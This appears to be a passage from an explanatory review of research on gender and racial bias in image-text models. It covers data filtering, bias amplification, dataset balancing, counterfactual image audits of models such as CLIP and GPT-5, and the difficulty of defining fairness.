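Text containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" was less likely to survive than text with other identity words. To study the images, Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software to label about 11,000 that showed a single face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more images labelled male than female. Afterwards, there were 63.9% more. A small difference in survival rates was enough to cause this:

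ratio after filtering = ratio before × (survival rate for men / survival rate for women).

The reported figures imply that the filter kept about 28.6% of images of men and 24.8% of images of women, which raised the ratio of male to female images from 1.421 to about 1.64 (1.421 × 1.153 ≈ 1.64). The gap also grew under a second labelling method, from 26% more male than female images to 39% more. The filter removed some age groups more often, including older women and younger men.

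Hong's group calls this "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already less common lost more of their images. The pattern doesn't hold for race. Images that the second method labelled Black passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian ones, although White people made up 66.8% of the faces before filtering. That method uses CLIP's internal representation to compare each face with photographs of people who reported their own race, so its labels reflect how CLIP groups people, which may differ from how people would label them.

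Language affected what the filter kept more than gender did. English texts made up 35.5% of the data and 48% of them passed the filter, so their share would rise to about 57%. This is probably largely because CLIP was trained on English text. The filter also removed a larger share of the data from websites in non-Western countries.

Some groups may appear more often on websites with poor descriptions, in which case even a filter with no social bias would remove more of their images. The survival rates therefore don't prove that CLIP filtering removes a picture because of who is in it. Either way, a model trained on the filtered data is trained on fewer images of those groups.

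### From skewed data to skewed models

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether their counts predict bias in trained models. For each of more than 2,000 words for occupations and social roles, such as "sailor", they took the images whose text contained the word and that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how much more closely CLIP associated the word with pictures of women than with pictures of men:

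d = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities.

A straight line through the results for CLIP had an R² (the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for) between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures were used in the test. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the test measured the share of women in the images that each word produced, and R² was about 0.64. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

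The researchers summarise this by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias. That figure is an R², which measures how well the line fits, not the size of a model's bias or the share of it that the data caused. Suppose the training images for three jobs show 40%, 50% and 60% women, and a model generates 30%, 50% and 70%. A line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the model has doubled the imbalance.

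The fit between the counts and a model's bias doesn't show that the counts caused the bias. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a different collection from the one the researchers counted, yet the counts predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. Many web datasets probably share the same links between jobs and gender. To isolate the effect of the counts, researchers would have to change them in the training data and retrain the model.

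Counts also can't show whether a model uses gender to reach an answer, since even a perfect model's answers would follow the skew in the data. To find out, researchers have to change the person in a picture and keep everything else the same, including the skateboard.

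## Experiments that balance or swap gender and race

Some researchers have retrained the model on training data with a different balance of women and men, while others have kept the same model and changed the person in the picture.

### Bias amplification

Models can exaggerate the differences between women and men in their training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, called this bias amplification. They measured it on COCO and on imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with an activity and who is doing it. For each activity, they calculated a bias score:

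b(activity, woman) = c(activity, woman) / (c(activity, woman) + c(activity, man)),

where c counts the images with that activity and gender. The score for men works the same way. In imSitu's training images, 67% of the people cooking are women. A model that predicted the activity and the person's gender together chose a woman for 84% of cooking images, so it amplified the bias by 17 points.

For an overall figure, they took the more common gender for each activity in training and averaged

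b(model's predictions) − b(training data)

over all activities. The average was 5.0 points for imSitu and 3.6 points for COCO, where they used objects instead of activities. Amplification was greater where the training data were more skewed.

A model can amplify a skew just by defaulting to the more common gender when its prediction is uncertain. Suppose 67% of the people in a set of cooking images are women, and a model identifies gender correctly in half of the images and labels the rest "woman". Women would then make up 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100%, or about 84%, of its predictions.

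Zhao and colleagues corrected the predictions rather than the data. Their method looks for the best labels for the whole test set that keep each activity's gender ratio within five points of its training ratio. This reduced amplification from 4.2 to 2.5 points on imSitu's test set and from 4.0 to 2.1 on COCO's, with almost no loss of accuracy. But even if the method removed all the amplification, the predictions would still have the training data's skew, with women making up about two thirds of the people cooking.

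### Why equal numbers were not enough

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing the training data would stop amplification. Their models named objects or activities and did not have to predict gender. A separate classifier then tried to guess the person's gender from those labels alone:

- **Dataset leakage** is how often the classifier is right when it receives the correct labels.
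- **Model leakage** is how often it is right when it receives the model's predictions.

They tested the classifier on equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would score 50%. A model's random mistakes also hide some information about gender. To allow for this, the researchers changed correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's, then calculated

amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same accuracy.

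They balanced the data by removing images until each label appeared about equally often with women and men.

| Training data | Images | Dataset leakage | Dataset leakage at the model's accuracy | Model leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
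| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the correct labels, but much less from the models' predictions. On COCO, model leakage and expected leakage both fell by about 7 points, so amplification hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on things nobody had labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will predict "cooking" too often for women. COCO labels only 80 types of object, so researchers can't balance everything else in its photographs.

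Another result supports this explanation. When the researchers covered people in COCO with black boxes, amplification fell to 5.3 points but did not disappear, so some of the amplification probably came from the surroundings.

The measure may overstate amplification, because the classifier received the correct labels as yes or no but the model's predictions as detailed scores. A slightly raised score for "handbag" could be a clue to gender even if the model didn't predict a handbag. Balancing removed almost three quarters of the COCO images and lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 53.8 to 42.9.

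Training the model to hide gender from a second network worked better. With the original COCO data, this reduced amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points and lowered the F1 score by only 1.2. Combining it with balanced data reduced amplification to 2.5 points, but the F1 score fell to 39.0.

### Replacing the people in training images

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried to remove the links between gender and unlabelled features as well. They put both a woman and a man into every scene:

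1. Mask the main person in a COCO photograph.
2. Have an image generator fill the space with 30 versions of a woman and 30 of a man.
3. Rank the versions by how well they match the caption and preserve the original objects and colours.
4. Keep the best woman and the best man.

Each background then appears equally often with both genders, so children in the background no longer predict a woman, even if nobody has labelled them.

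The table compares this with resampling for ResNet-50. Accuracy is mean average precision. To calculate the gender ratio, the researchers masked the people in test images, counted how often the model predicted each gender, and divided the larger count by the smaller, so 1 means no preference. Extra leakage is model leakage minus dataset leakage.

| Training data | Accuracy | Gender ratio | Extra leakage |
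|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Rarer combinations repeated | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Common combinations removed | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Originals plus generated people of the other gender | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Generated people only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Using only generated people almost eliminated the preference and reduced accuracy only slightly. Training the model to hide gender left less extra leakage (3.3) but lowered accuracy to 63.3.

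Mixing real and generated people introduced a new shortcut. Most of the original photographs showed men, so most of the added images showed women, and models could treat traces of editing as a sign of a woman. To test this, Hirota and colleagues regenerated a random body part in real test photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on the mix predicted 3.7 men for every woman on the original test photographs but only 1.5 on the edited ones. The true ratio was 2.3 in both sets. When the model was trained only on generated people, the predicted ratio hardly changed, from 1.9 to 1.8.

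The generated people also differed from the originals in more than gender. Workers who compared 300 original photographs with their edited versions judged the objects held or nearby to be similar in 57% of cases and the objects' colours in 46%. Without the filters, the figures were 9% and 7%. The generator could therefore still give women and men different things to hold or wear, which may explain some of the remaining leakage.

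### Balancing CLIP's training data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested balancing at a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP on a billion image-text pairs each. Their algorithm gives each pair a probability q of staying in the training data, chosen so that

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0.

Here s is 1 if the pair shows a woman and 0 otherwise, π is the target share of women, and y is 1 if the pair shows a given occupation. Suppose there are 20 female and 80 male pilots and the target is 50%. Keeping all the women and a quarter of the men satisfies the condition, because 20 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 80 × 0.5 = 0. A similar condition balances the number of women and men overall.

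They measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a preference for "man" or "woman" when an image gives no evidence of either. Association bias is the difference in how strongly the model links women and men to occupations.

Balancing gender and occupation reduced both representation bias and association bias. When the researchers also tried to remove links between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases, representation bias fell further, but association bias was worse than with balancing alone. They suggest that the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

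Representation bias depended heavily on the last data the model saw, even if that was only 10% of its training. Developers could therefore reduce it by training an existing model a little longer on balanced data. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, so brief training on it at the end had less effect.

Balancing improved image classification on average but made models worse at finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. The researchers traced the decline to the removal of images containing people. Such images are rare in many classification tests but make up more than 40% of COCO.

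The loss did not appear when they trained SigLIP, a newer kind of model, on 10 billion examples from data filtered for quality. Balancing raised its ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images for which it ranked a correct caption in its top five from 86.0% to 87.1%.

Association bias in SigLIP was measured by showing it a woman and a man and asking which one had a given occupation. The table gives the difference between how often SigLIP chose the woman and how often it chose the man, for the occupation where this difference was largest.

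| Test photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

Balancing reduced the largest gap by 12–28%, but with a gap of 29.9 points, a model still chooses one gender about 65% of the time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough by itself.

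### Changing the person in the picture

To test how a trained model responds to gender or race, researchers make parallel images, which show the same scene with a different person.

In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used the image generator Midjourney to create PAIRS, an image dataset of 50 scenes. Each scene has four versions, showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. Many of the scenes are ambiguous. For example, a person wearing scrubs in a hospital could be a doctor or a nurse.

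Researchers asked four open models from 2023 to choose between two occupations, one male-dominated and one female-dominated. A male-dominated choice scored 1, a female-dominated choice −1 and a refusal 0. All four scored significantly higher for men than for women. On questions about status, such as whether someone was wealthy or poor, three models tended to rate white people higher, but the difference was significant for only two.

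When four models chose between a criminal and an innocent explanation for ten scenes that could suggest a crime, their choices did not differ significantly by race. Their answers to open-ended questions about the same scenes did show some racial differences. When the person wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with crime or prison, three did so for the white man, and none did for the white woman. These differences come from a few pictures, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

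*SocialCounterfactuals* has far more images. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, generated more than five million images and kept 170,832, in sets that vary gender, race or physical characteristics. They then searched them using neutral descriptions such as "a construction worker" and measured

MaxSkew = largest value of log(group's share of the results / its fair share).

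Six races and two genders make 12 groups, and each search returned 12 images. CLIP's average MaxSkew was 1.02, meaning the most over-represented group had about 2.8 times its fair share. However, 12 images drawn at random from equally large groups would also average about 1.0, because some group usually gets two or three images by luck. CLIP's score is therefore weak evidence of bias. Another model, ALIP, scored 1.40, which is stronger evidence.

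Howard and colleagues also trained CLIP further on the parallel images. Its MaxSkew fell to 0.77 for occupations left out of that training. Skew also fell on two sets of real photographs, from 0.27 to 0.22 and from 0.32 to 0.28, which suggests that the effect was not limited to generated images. The model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.3% to 55.4%.

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) used parallel images to test the text generated by five open models and one commercial model. Most of the text was harmless, but the models occasionally produced highly offensive descriptions, which a small audit like PAIRS could easily miss.

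### GPT-5 and other recent assistants

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs instead of generating whole scenes. They started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations and made ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders. The editing instructions allowed changes to the face but not to the clothes, pose or background.

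The researchers then showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated, and which would be more comfortable to approach for directions. Each question used 2,160 pairs. They showed each model every pair in both orders and kept a choice only if the model picked the same person both times.

The table shows the average share of answers that went to whichever group in a pair the model chose more often. Random answers would score about 58% rather than 50% because there are few photographs for each pair.

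| Model | Income | Education | Comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

On income, models tended to choose men over women. White men often won these comparisons, and Black women often lost them. On the question about asking for directions, models tended to choose women.

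These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large it is. A model that estimated two people's incomes at $60,000 and $61,000 could choose the second person every time.

Models were also instructed to estimate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A model that correctly estimated a common prejudice would therefore appear biased. Chen and colleagues report similar results with other wordings, but the models' choices are weak evidence of how they would treat people in practice.

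In another task, closer to a real decision, the researchers gave models a job title, a short biography and one of the portraits, and asked them to recommend a salary. There were 50 biographies for each occupation and 24,000 combinations in total. Changing only the face could change the recommended salary, most strongly for chief executives, but the size and direction of the effect varied with the model and occupation. Gender gaps were usually smaller than racial ones.

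### Edits, refusals and wording

Text audits can change a person's race or sex without changing anything else, whereas editing an image may also change other details. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) presents the same medical case with eight combinations of race and sex and keeps every other word the same.

*GeoBiaset* (2026), which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, has 28 versions of each scene. Its creators note that the background and the person's position may vary between versions. The editing prompt also specifies a "pretty" person who looks as if they belong in the scene, and the generator may interpret that differently for different groups.

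When Chen and colleagues checked their edits, the average change was about six times larger inside the face area than outside it. The edits also altered expressions in 12% of the images, but removing those images left the preferences about whom to approach largely the same.

Another concern was that a woman's face on a man's body might look odd. On a multiple-choice question about salary, the gap between women and men was 12.9% across all images, 11.2% when the edited gender matched the original person's, and 14.8% when it did not. The gap therefore doesn't depend entirely on mismatched bodies. But the women and men in the matched images come from different original photographs, so that comparison no longer holds the rest of the image constant, as the edits did.

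Just flipping a picture from left to right changed about 18% of the models' salary answers, although the differences between groups did not change significantly. Different answers to a single pair of images are therefore poor evidence of bias.

Refusals can also hide a difference. Fraser and Kiritchenko scored each refusal as 0, so a model that refused every question would appear perfectly fair. One of their models refused about 40% of the status questions. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their comparisons, mostly because of refusals. The discard rate varied more by race on the question about approaching someone than on the others, so the remaining answers to that question may not be representative.

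### Correct answers and fair answers

Removing social bias from data has some of the same problems as removing language priors. After women and men are balanced for each activity, the presence of children in an image can still be a clue to gender, just as phrases still predicted the answer after single words were balanced. Changing the data can also create a new clue, such as the editing traces in Hirota's mixed dataset.

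Researchers can use accuracy to test a debiasing method only when a question has a correct answer. A photograph can show whether a banana is green, so they can measure accuracy on unusual bananas, but a face doesn't show what someone earns. In *GeoBiaset*, all 28 versions of a scene have the same location, so there is a correct answer. If a model identifies the location less often when the person looks Black, it is making more mistakes, regardless of how fairness is defined.

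For ambiguous pictures, Fraser and Kiritchenko consider a model's responses fair if it either declines to choose or gives the same pattern of answers for every group. A model that calls everyone in scrubs a nurse would meet the second standard, although it would be wrong about every doctor.

Researchers also have to choose what balance to aim for. Zhao and colleagues used the proportions in the training data, while Alabdulmohsin and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of women and men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared generated pictures with labour statistics. The models showed men in 93.0% of pictures of stereotypically male occupations and 22.5% of pictures of stereotypically female ones, which was more skewed than the real workforce. A model that matched the workforce would pass that test but still show mostly men in some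 jobs, and researchers can't use statistics to decide whether that is fair.

It isn't always clear that a model should treat everyone the same. When asked for a story about a runner, LLaVA gave a Black man a childhood in a low-income neighbourhood and a white woman successful parents and a private school. Fraser and Kiritchenko point out that ignoring race in such stories can deny the discrimination people face, while repeatedly linking Black characters with hardship reinforces a stereotype. They think the right balance depends on how people use the system.
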